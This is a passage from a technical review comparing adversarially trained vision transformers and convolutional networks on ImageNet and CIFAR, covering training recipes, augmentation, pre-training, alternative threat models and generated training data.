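| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 150 | 50.02 |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal | 900 | 53.50 |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 60 | 38.30 |
| Swin-B | Mao and colleagues | 360 or 1,200 | 48.10 |
| Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 1,200 | 56.16 |

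Scores span 19 points for ViT-B and 18 for Swin-B, with no change to either architecture. By contrast, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.34 points when Liu, Dong and colleagues train both. The 38.30% that Mo and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence of what Swin-B can achieve. They stopped training after 10 epochs to save time.

The amount of training explains only part of the range. The ViT-B of Singh and colleagues scores 7 points more than that of Mao and colleagues, with fewer than half as many adversarial training passes. The exact ratio is uncertain because Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs for the models of Mao and colleagues, while Debenedetti and colleagues, who asked the developers by email, give 300. The two papers also quote slightly different scores for the Swin-B (48.10% and 47.42%), so they may describe different releases.

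### Weaker attacks at the start of training

Early in adversarial training, a transformer has to learn the classes and resist attacks at the same time. Mo and colleagues make this easier by weakening the attack for the first few epochs.

Attention random dropping changes the gradient that the attack follows. An attention layer adds its output $A(z)$ to its input $z$, so the gradient flowing back through it gets multiplied by $\partial A/\partial z + 1$. During the warm-up, this factor becomes

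$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{n}{n_w}$$

where $n$ is the current epoch and $n_w$ the length of the warm-up. When $u$ is 0, the attack gets no information about how the image affects that layer's attention. The forward pass stays the same, so the model still classifies with all of its attention layers.

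Perturbation random masking removes the perturbation from a randomly chosen share of the patches at each attack step, and this share falls from 1 to 0 on the same schedule. Halfway through the warm-up, the attack loses half of its attention gradients on average and can use only 98 of the 196 patches at a time. After the warm-up, training continues as plain adversarial training.

On ImageNet, the two changes together raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points for ViT-B but only 0.7 for Swin-B. The plain ViT-B had probably not learnt the task well in ten epochs, and the warm-up helped it learn more in that time. The gain could be smaller in a longer run, which Mo and colleagues did not try on ImageNet.

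Debenedetti and colleagues used a simpler warm-up that raises ε gradually over the first ten epochs. It added only 0.66 points to XCiT-S12 on full ImageNet, and most of their improvement came from data augmentation.

### The dispute over data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images so that the network never sees the same one twice. Light augmentation crops and flips images and shifts their colours a little. Heavy augmentation, which is usual for transformers, adds four methods: MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

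Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained XCiT-S12 with the usual heavy augmentation, and it reached only 28.70% AutoAttack accuracy. A ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained with a smoother activation function reached 35.51%, so the convolutional network looked clearly better. Debenedetti and colleagues then changed the transformer's training recipe step by step.

| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
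|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| with ε warm-up | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| and light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| and weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

The final model scores 6 points higher than the ResNet-50, with no change to its architecture. The experiment also shows that settings that work well in normal training may not suit adversarial training. In training without attacks, the usual recipe gives XCiT-S12 the higher clean accuracy, 80.53% against 78.96%.

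The recipe helped other networks too. DeiT-S rose from 32.70% to 37.90%, while ConvNeXt-T, which had failed to train with heavy augmentation, reached 44.44%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples already make training so hard that heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity without an equal benefit.

But Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can help a lot if adversarial training starts from a network that already classifies clean images well. Their table adds one change at a time and gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

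| Training | ViT-S | ViT-S + CS | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T + CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops only, 50 epochs | 31.8 | 34.4 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| Normally trained start | 39.1 | 44.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| and heavy augmentation | 39.2 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| and 300 epochs | 44.0 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |

Heavy augmentation added about 5 points to both ConvNeXt models and almost nothing to the ViTs within 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues argue that ViTs need longer training to benefit from it. In the last row, both ViTs gained more than 4 points from the extra epochs, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the table has no 300-epoch ViT with light augmentation.

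Training from random weights failed for both groups. Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation, instead of starting from normally trained weights.

Heavy augmentation can also work without starting from a normally trained model. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Swin-S from random weights and measured 48.7% without RandAugment or MixUp, 49.7% with RandAugment, and 54.9% with both. Label smoothing then added 0.5 points and averaging the weights over training added 0.2, bringing the score to 55.6%. They tested on only 1,000 images, so these last two gains could easily be chance, but the 5.2-point gain from MixUp is less likely to be. The advice to use light augmentation therefore seems to apply to shorter runs from random weights, not to adversarial training in general.

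The effect of weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small during training, depends just as much on the rest of the recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues gained 3 points by raising it to 0.5. When Singh and colleagues tried 0.5 in their recipe, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, and ViT-S with the same kind of stem fell from 44.0% to 37.2%. Liu, Dong and colleagues got their best result with no weight decay at all. Weight decay and augmentation both reduce overfitting, so a recipe with plenty of augmentation may need less weight decay. Copying one setting from a paper without the others may lose more accuracy than the setting gained in that paper.

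### What pre-training adds

In the table above, the models of Singh and colleagues scored 4.5 to 9.9 points higher when adversarial training started from a normally trained classifier. That classifier was trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. A normally trained classifier is easy to attack, but it already has useful features, so more of the adversarial training can go toward making them robust.

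Pre-training on more images gave no clear further gain. Singh and colleagues also started from networks trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. This changed ConvNeXt-T's score by +0.2 points after 50 epochs and −0.3 after 300, and ViT-B's by −0.4.

Even the basic advantage of starting from a pre-trained model may disappear in long training runs. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared several starting points for their training recipe.

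| Model | Starting point | AutoAttack on 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random weights | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | Normal training on ImageNet-21k | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random weights | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 42.8 |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k seems mainly to save time in adversarial training. By the 100th epoch, the pre-trained model was about as robust as the one trained from random weights, but its final score was no higher. The CLIP image encoder was a worse starting point than random weights, possibly because it had learnt to match images with text. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues, adversarial training had to rebuild its features.

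SimMIM is a form of masked image modelling, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MIMIR, by Xu and colleagues, also pre-trains with masked images but is designed specifically for adversarial robustness. Its Swin-B scores 55.90% in the Model Zoo. Under attack, it classifies 13 fewer of the 5,000 test images correctly than the Swin-B of Liu, Dong and colleagues, which started from random weights. The two Swin-L models also score almost the same. The final scores are therefore no evidence that masked pre-training makes Swin more robust than a good recipe without it. Masked pre-training could still be worthwhile if it reaches the same score with less computation.

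### Longer training and stronger attacks

Mo and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the length of adversarial training on small datasets and recommended against longer runs. On ImageNet, however, Singh and colleagues found that going from 50 to 300 epochs added between 2.0 and 4.8 points for the four models in their table.

Adding attack steps during training matters less. Singh and colleagues use two steps of APGD per image. For ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, using two steps instead of one added 1.1 points in a 50-epoch run, and a third step added 0.7 in a 300-epoch run. For the larger ConvNeXt-B, the third step added only 0.14. Replacing two-step APGD with two-step PGD lowered a ConvNeXt-T's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points but raised its clean accuracy by 1.8.

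A better recipe can also outperform longer training. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% with 150 passes per image, while the same architecture reached 44.4% with 220 passes under Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe. Singh and colleagues chose their checkpoints on 4,000 images outside the test set, so this selection didn't inflate their scores.

### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

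The next table compares transformers with convolutional networks of similar size trained by the same group. All scores come from the 5,000 RobustBench images.

| Recipe | Transformer | Convolutional network | Transformer's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-B, 56.16 | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82 | +0.34 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-L, 59.56 | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48 | +1.08 |
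| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S + CS, 48.08 | ConvNeXt-T + CS, 49.46 | −1.38 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B + CS, 54.66 | ConvNeXt-B + CS, 56.14 | −1.48 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S12, 41.78 | ConvNeXt-T, 44.44 | −2.66 |

Swin scores slightly higher than ConvNeXt, while ViT and XCiT score lower. Swin-B leads by only 17 images, too few to rule out chance. These pairs don't support the claim that transformers in general are more robust.

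Liu, Dong and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers. They argue that Swin's combination of attention with a hierarchy of increasingly coarse patches helps the network focus on global features. But in their results section they describe the robustness of convolutional networks as "competitive (albeit slightly worse)", which summarizes their scores better.

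Much of the apparent advantage of transformers comes from comparing them with older convolutional networks. In tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues on 1,000 images, Swin-S scored 55.6% and ResNet-101, which is of similar size, scored 42.2%. But ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, scored 54.3%, about 12 points above ResNet-101 and only 1.3 below Swin-S. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Mo and colleagues' small Swin scored 71.80% at ε = 8/255 and ResNet-50 scored 61.00%, but they didn't include a modern convolutional network.

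Liu, Dong and colleagues think modern design choices matter more than attention. They point to cutting the image into patches at the start, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Their scores are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't change these features one at a time. They note that some newer training methods don't suit ResNets, so part of the 12-point gap may come from training.

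Singh and colleagues tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, which helps separate the effect of attention from that of the overall layout. Like ViT, it keeps the same number of tokens throughout, but it uses convolutions instead of attention. When both networks had a convolutional stem, Isotropic ConvNeXt scored 45.90% and ViT-S scored 48.08%. Without the stem, they were about level, at 44.22% and 44.04%. Ordinary ConvNeXt's lead over ViT therefore probably comes from its layout, which merges the image into coarser and coarser grids, rather than from its convolutions. Swin has such a layout too, which would explain why it scores about as well as ConvNeXt.

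Training two networks the same way doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the recipe can suit one of them better. When both started from normally trained weights and trained for 50 epochs with only random crops, ViT-S with a convolutional stem scored 44.3% and the matching ConvNeXt-T scored 42.2%. With heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-T led by 47.5% to 44.0%. The fairest test would tune the recipe separately for each network with the same amount of computation, and none of these papers does that fully.

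Better training also narrows the gap. In the most basic version of Singh and colleagues' recipe, ViT-S with its usual patch stem was 5.3 points behind ConvNeXt-T. With the full recipe and a convolutional stem in both networks, the gap was 1.4 points.

### Attacks that training did not use

All of these models were trained against ℓ∞ changes. Singh and colleagues also attacked them under ℓ2 with a budget of 2 and under ℓ1 with a budget of 75. The ℓ1 distance sums the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker with a budget of 75 can change 75 of the image's 150,528 colour values across their full range. The ℓ2 budget allows only four changes of that size, or a change to every value of about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

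| Model | Trained by | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B + CS | Singh and colleagues | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |
| ConvNeXt-B + CS | Singh and colleagues | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 56.16 | 47.86 | 23.91 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 55.82 | 44.68 | 21.23 |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 47.60 | 49.38 | 23.74 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 38.12 | 22.08 | 4.48 |

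The budgets for the different norms aren't calibrated to one another, so scores are comparable only within a column. ViT-B with a convolutional stem is 1.5 points behind the matching ConvNeXt-B under ℓ∞, but 7.2 points ahead under ℓ2 and 8.7 ahead under ℓ1. XCiT-L12 is more than 8 points behind Swin-B under ℓ∞ but slightly ahead under ℓ2. Someone using the ℓ∞ leaderboard could therefore pick the wrong model if the attacker isn't limited to ℓ∞ changes.

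This is the best evidence for transformers, but it applies more to ViT than to transformers as a group, because Swin-B's ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores are close to those of the two ConvNeXt-B models.

The stem has a surprisingly large effect on these scores. Replacing the patch stem of ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional one raised its ℓ∞ score by less than 1 point after 300 epochs, but its ℓ2 score rose from 38.0% to 48.4% and its ℓ1 score from 14.9% to 24.5%. The change adds only 0.1% to the number of parameters. Singh and colleagues then varied the size of the filters in the first layer of the two-layer stem:

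| First-layer filter | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Smaller filters gave much better protection against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks but slightly worse protection against ℓ∞. The stems in this test started from random weights. When the whole network started from normally trained weights instead, the 3×3 filter's ℓ∞ disadvantage became negligible. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps so much, and it doesn't always help. In ViT-B, after 50 epochs, it raised the ℓ2 score by 2.2 points but lowered the ℓ1 score by 1.9.

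Tuning a training recipe for ℓ∞ robustness alone can make a model less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. When Singh and colleagues added heavy augmentation to ConvNeXt-T with its usual patch stem, the ℓ∞ score rose by 4.9 points, but the ℓ2 score fell by 4.3 and the ℓ1 score by 4.0. A paper that reported only ℓ∞ would have shown the gain and missed both drops.

### Higher test resolution and larger budgets

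Test image resolution also affects the score. Singh and colleagues trained all their models on 224×224 images, but the models can be tested at other sizes. Higher resolution gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but it also gives the network more detail. For ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, the extra detail outweighed the attacker's advantage up to a certain resolution.

| Test resolution | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
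|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| 224 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| 256 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31.0 |
| 288 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 29.8 |
| 320 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 27.9 |

Testing at 256×256 added 1.2 points at the usual budget without any further training. That is more than three times the gap between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B under the recipe of Liu, Dong and colleagues. A higher resolution might help Swin-B too, so ConvNeXt's 57.3% at 256×256 and their Swin-B's 56.16% at 224×224 don't show that ConvNeXt is more robust. Testing at 256×256 also takes more compute, because each image has 31% more pixels than at 224×224.

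At ε = 8/255, input resolutions above 256 lower AutoAttack accuracy because the extra pixel values help the attacker more than the extra detail helps the network.

Model rankings can also change with the perturbation budget. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that its developers had trained against changes of up to 16/255. At 4/255 it scored 41.0%, while a ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 scored 46.7%. At 8/255 the order reversed. Training for a large budget lowers accuracy at a small one, so a score at 4/255 disadvantages such a model. Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets instead of relying on one.

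A model doesn't always need to train at 8/255 to score well at that budget. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem trained only at 4/255, but it scored 30.4% at 8/255 and 224×224, higher than the 28.7% of an XCiT-L12 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained at 8/255 from the start. Singh and colleagues trained a 50-epoch version of the ConvNeXt-B for another 25 epochs at 8/255. It reached 33.2%, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.7%.

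## CIFAR scores and what explains them

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 provide much less training data than ImageNet, with 50,000 images of 32×32 pixels each, compared with about 1.28 million larger photographs. For years the highest AutoAttack scores on both CIFAR datasets came from WideResNets, convolutional networks with many more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Transformers caught up only after researchers began training them on tens of millions of computer-generated images.

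The scores below are for ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255 unless the text gives another threat model.

### Why transformers trailed

A ViT has to learn relationships that are built into a convolutional network, such as the link between neighbouring pixels, and it tends to overfit with only 50,000 training images. XCiT-S12 reached 39.49% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained it from random weights. The WideResNet-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES in 2019 reached 53.08%, also without extra images.

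Patch size is another obstacle. The usual patches divide a CIFAR image into only four pieces, which leaves attention almost nothing to relate. Smaller patches solve this but take more computation. The ViT-B/2 of Wu and colleagues uses 2×2 patches, which divide a CIFAR image into 256 pieces. That is more than a standard ViT gets from a 224×224 photograph, so the CIFAR image takes more computation despite being smaller.

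### Fine-tuning XCiT on CIFAR

Debenedetti and colleagues made up for CIFAR's shortage of images by first training XCiT adversarially on ImageNet, at the same 8/255 perturbation budget they later used on CIFAR. One-step attacks caused label leaking, where the network learns to read the correct label from the perturbation, so they switched to two-step attacks.

They then reduced the patches to 4×4 pixels and trained for another 20 epochs on CIFAR, using TRADES with a ten-step attack. They raised the learning rate to four times its pre-training value, which was probably necessary because they had altered the layers that process the patches. They also removed the colour shifts and made the random crops milder. Their ImageNet crops could keep as little as 8% of the image, which on CIFAR would leave about 80 pixels.

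The table compares the results with WideResNets from the Model Zoo of Croce and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and "AA" stands for AutoAttack accuracy.

| Model | Images beyond CIFAR | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 90.06 | 56.14 | 67.34 | 32.19 |
| XCiT-M12 | ImageNet | 91.30 | 57.27 | 69.21 | 34.21 |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet | 91.73 | 57.58 | 70.76 | 35.08 |
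| WideResNet-28-10, Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet, reduced in size | 87.11 | 54.92 | 59.23 | 28.42 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | none | 85.29 | 57.14 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | generated images | 88.54 | 64.20 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | additional photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 | 69.15 | 36.88 |

The WideResNet-28-10 is the closest match for XCiT because it was also pretrained on ImageNet. XCiT-S12 beats it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. But the best WideResNet in the table is 8.3 points ahead of XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 ahead on CIFAR-100. Enlarging XCiT from M12 to L12 added only 0.31 points on CIFAR-10.

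Debenedetti and colleagues also tested how much XCiT-S12 depends on pre-training.

| Starting weights | Training images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 82.84 | 39.49 |
| Random | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 80.01 | 47.88 |
| ImageNet pre-training | CIFAR-10 | 90.06 | 56.14 |

Generated images raised AutoAttack accuracy by 8.4 points, half as much as pre-training did, and slightly lowered clean accuracy. These results made them look like a poor substitute for real photographs in 2022, but better image generators and much longer training have since made them a better one.

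### What generated images add

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new labelled images. A comparison of three WideResNet-70-16 models shows that the quality of those images matters as much as their number.

| Trained by | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack (%) |
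|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million, older generator | 800 | 64.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million, older generator | 2,000 | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million, newer generator | 2,000 | 70.69 |

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used half as many generated images as Gowal and colleagues but scored 4.58 points higher. Their CIFAR-100 model reached 42.67%, 8.03 points above the previous best model without outside data.

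Wu and colleagues used the same 50 million images to train transformers. They trained a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs each time, varying the share of generated images in the training data. The scores come from 40-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 20% | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
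| 80% | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

An epoch in this work normally means 50,000 images, whatever the size of the pool. With real images alone, the model trains on each one 1,000 times and has many chances to memorise it. With 90% generated images, it draws 45 million times from a pool of 50 million, so it trains on each generated image less than once on average. Even a 10% share of generated images raises clean accuracy by almost 12 points. A model that trains only on generated images does about as well as the best mixture.

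Wang and colleagues found that WideResNets did best with 80% generated images in the training data. Wu and colleagues found 90% best for ViTs, and take this as further evidence that ViTs need more data. However, the accuracy difference between 80% and 90% is only 25 test images, too few to show that the two architectures work best with different mixtures. The collapse without generated images is much better evidence that ViTs need a lot of data.

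Besides generating images for adversarial training, diffusion models may help by supplying a training signal. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent gains across settings and datasets.

### From 71.31% to 74.97%

For their main runs, Wu and colleagues mixed 80% generated and 20% real images. They trained a standard ViT with ten-step TRADES, heavy label smoothing and an averaged copy of the weights. Their models are ViT-B/2, with 85 million parameters, and ViT-L/2, with 302 million. The hours in the table are estimates based on the training speeds they report for a v4-256, a large group of Google's TPU chips.

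| Model | Epochs | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 2.6 hours |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 | 8.5 hours |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 | 7.9 hours |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 43 hours |

The models in the two middle rows take about the same time to train. Tripling the smaller model's training time helped slightly more than switching to the larger model, though the difference of 35 test images could be chance. The smaller model also needs less than a third as much computation for each prediction, so longer training is the better choice if predictions have to use little computation.

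The last step combines the larger model with five times as many epochs and adds more than either change did alone. It isn't clear whether the two changes reinforce each other, because nobody trained ViT-B/2 for 10,000 epochs or ViT-L/2 for 6,000 in this setting.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had a much larger effect than size or training length. Researchers usually train WideResNets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps grow and shrink with the gradient. Wu and colleagues used Lion, which keeps a running average of the gradients and uses only its sign, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount at each step. They trained both architectures with both optimisers to check whether Lion explained their gains.

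| Model | Optimiser | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | SGD | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Lion | 92.47 | 67.42 |
| ViT-B/2 | SGD | 75.06 | not reported |
| ViT-B/2 | Lion | 94.35 | 71.31 |

Lion hardly changed the WideResNet's score, so a WideResNet trained with SGD is a fair baseline. Training the WideResNet with Lion was unstable at first with the ViT's settings, and Wu and colleagues had to halve the learning rate and double the weight decay. They didn't describe a similar search for the ViT with SGD, for which they used the learning rate Wang and colleagues had chosen for WideResNets. The experiment therefore shows that a WideResNet's SGD settings fail on a ViT, but better settings might work.

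### Do transformers beat WideResNets?

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets...* claims gains of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100 over the previous best models. Whether vision transformers outperform WideResNets depends on which models are compared.

| Dataset | Transformer | WideResNet | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs: 74.97 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs: 71.07 | +3.90 |
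| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs: 74.97 | WideResNet-94-16, 10,000 epochs: 73.71 | +1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs: 72.17 | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs: 70.69 | +1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs: 71.31 | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs: 70.69 | +0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2, 6,000 epochs: 44.07 | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs: 42.67 | +1.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs: 42.74 | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs: 42.67 | +0.07 |

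Most of ViT-L/2's reported lead over the RaWideResNet on CIFAR-10 comes from longer training. ViT-L/2 leads by 1.1 points after 2,000 epochs and gains the other 2.8 from 8,000 more epochs, which the RaWideResNet was not trained for.

The WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is a better comparison for the ViT. Wu and colleagues discuss it separately but left it out of their main table because its training images weren't public and they had nearly finished their experiments when it appeared. They report that it also trained for 10,000 epochs. It had more parameters than the ViT and six times as many unique generated images (300 million against 50 million), which were of slightly higher quality. The ViT still classified 126 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack and 208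 more without an attack.

A lead of 126 images is about twice its standard error if the two samples are treated as independent, so it probably isn't due only to chance in the choice of test images. But the comparison uses one training run of each model, so random variation between runs could account for part of the lead.

Neither model clearly used more computation in training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the training of their best model at over 10²¹ operations. ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images, and its training speed suggests that a forward pass takes about 71 billion operations per image. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step attacks multiply that by nine. Training ViT-L/2 therefore took roughly 10²¹ operations. This estimate could be off by a factor of two, because some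 researchers count a multiplication and an addition as one operation and others as two.

At equal training length and with the same generated images, ViT-L/2 leads the WideResNet-70-16 by 1.48 points, or 148 test images, but by the same estimate needs almost twice as much computation per image. ViT-B/2 needs only about half as much as the WideResNet, but its small lead depends on tuning β. With β at 5, the WideResNet's own setting, the two nearly tie. ViT-B/2 has 93.39% clean and 70.98% AutoAttack accuracy, and the WideResNet has 93.25% and 70.69%.

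Wu and colleagues stress that ViT-B/2 achieves this with a third of the parameters, but WideResNets can also be made smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-82-8, which scores 71.59% in the Model Zoo, 0.28 points higher than ViT-B/2, although the training data may differ. They list 20 million parameters for the 82-4 version, and a WideResNet's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so the 82-8 should have about 80 million, slightly fewer than ViT-B/2.

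On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 are tied in robust accuracy at equal training length, but ViT-B/2 has higher clean accuracy (77.92% against 75.22%). ViT-L/2 reaches 82.45% clean accuracy after 6,000 epochs. The longer run improved clean accuracy far more than robust accuracy.

When trained on enough generated images, a plain ViT does at least as well as a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and is probably somewhat better in the largest runs. This is a more modest claim than the title's, and the evidence doesn't show that attention is responsible. In Wu and colleagues' heat maps, the ViT responds to the whole object and the WideResNet mainly to its centre, but a few heat maps can't show what causes a difference in robustness. They also didn't train a modern convolutional network on the same images. On ImageNet, transformers lost most of their lead over older convolutional networks when compared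 with ConvNeXt, and the same could happen on CIFAR.

### Has anyone checked the record?

The 74.97% comes from the developers' own AutoAttack run. As of May 2026, the Model Zoo contains none of Wu and colleagues' models, and the WideResNet-94-16 is still first on its CIFAR-10 list. However, the Model Zoo omits some leaderboard models, so someone else may have repeated the evaluation.

There is no particular reason to suspect a large error. The model is an ordinary ViT without the random or step-like components that cause gradient masking. Developers' published scores for similar models have also been close to the Model Zoo's. The two differ by at most 0.11 points for six WideResNets that Wang and colleagues trained, covering both datasets and two threat models. An error of that size wouldn't erase the 1.26-point lead, but a stronger attack could still lower one model's score more than the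 other's.

An independent run would settle the exact score, since another table in the same paper gives 74.94% for the 10,000-epoch model. Anyone repeating the evaluation should also measure clean accuracy first, because Wu and colleagues trained in JAX and converted the weights to PyTorch for testing.

### Newer transformer results

Other recent CIFAR transformers score far lower, mostly because their developers were testing a training method rather than trying to set a record. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes correlations between a network's weights during adversarial training. The paper treats the weights as random variables and derives an upper bound on robust error that depends on these correlations.

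Computing the correlations directly would take too much memory, so S2O estimates them from the activations in the network's last layer. It computes the covariance matrix of the activations, inverts it and rescales it so that every diagonal entry is 1. Call the result $A_x$ for clean images and $A_{x'}$ for attacked ones. The training objective becomes

$$J = J_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\big(\|A_x\|_F^2 + \|A_{x'}\|_F^2\big)$$

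where $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. With only two activations and a correlation of 0.5 between them, that sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers it to 2.02.

Jin and colleagues took ViT-B and DeiT-S models pre-trained on ImageNet, reduced the patch size to 4×4 pixels, and trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs.

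| Model | Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | plain adversarial training | 85.53 | 48.33 |
| ViT-B | with S2O | 85.66 | 48.97 |
| DeiT-S | plain adversarial training | 84.13 | 47.26 |
| DeiT-S | with S2O | 84.42 | 48.36 |

S2O raises the scores by 0.64 and 1.10 points. With 10,000 test images and independent samples, the difference between two scores near 48% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. But both are positive, and PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, also gained 1.2 points with the CIFAR-10 setting of α, so S2O probably helps a little. It lengthened each epoch on PreActResNet-18 by about 20%.

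These ViT-B models score more than 20 points below ViT-B/2, even though they are newer and use ImageNet pre-training. They had larger patches, a fraction of the training and no generated images. They also trained with SGD, at the same initial learning rate as the ResNets but with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. SGD can therefore adversarially train a ViT that starts from pre-trained weights, a case that the optimiser test by Wu and colleagues didn't cover.

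*SORA* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by using very weak training attacks, often with a single step. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, where a network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. ViT-Small showed little sign of this problem on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but *SORA* describes ViTs as generally weaker than ResNets on such small datasets. ViTs therefore still have their old disadvantage when they are trained without large numbers of generated images.

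### How far scaling can go

Larger models, more images and better generators have all raised CIFAR-10 scores, but each further gain takes more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where the improvement will stop. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. With a few exceptions, they trained each model on every image only once, which separated the benefit of new images from that of repeating old ones.

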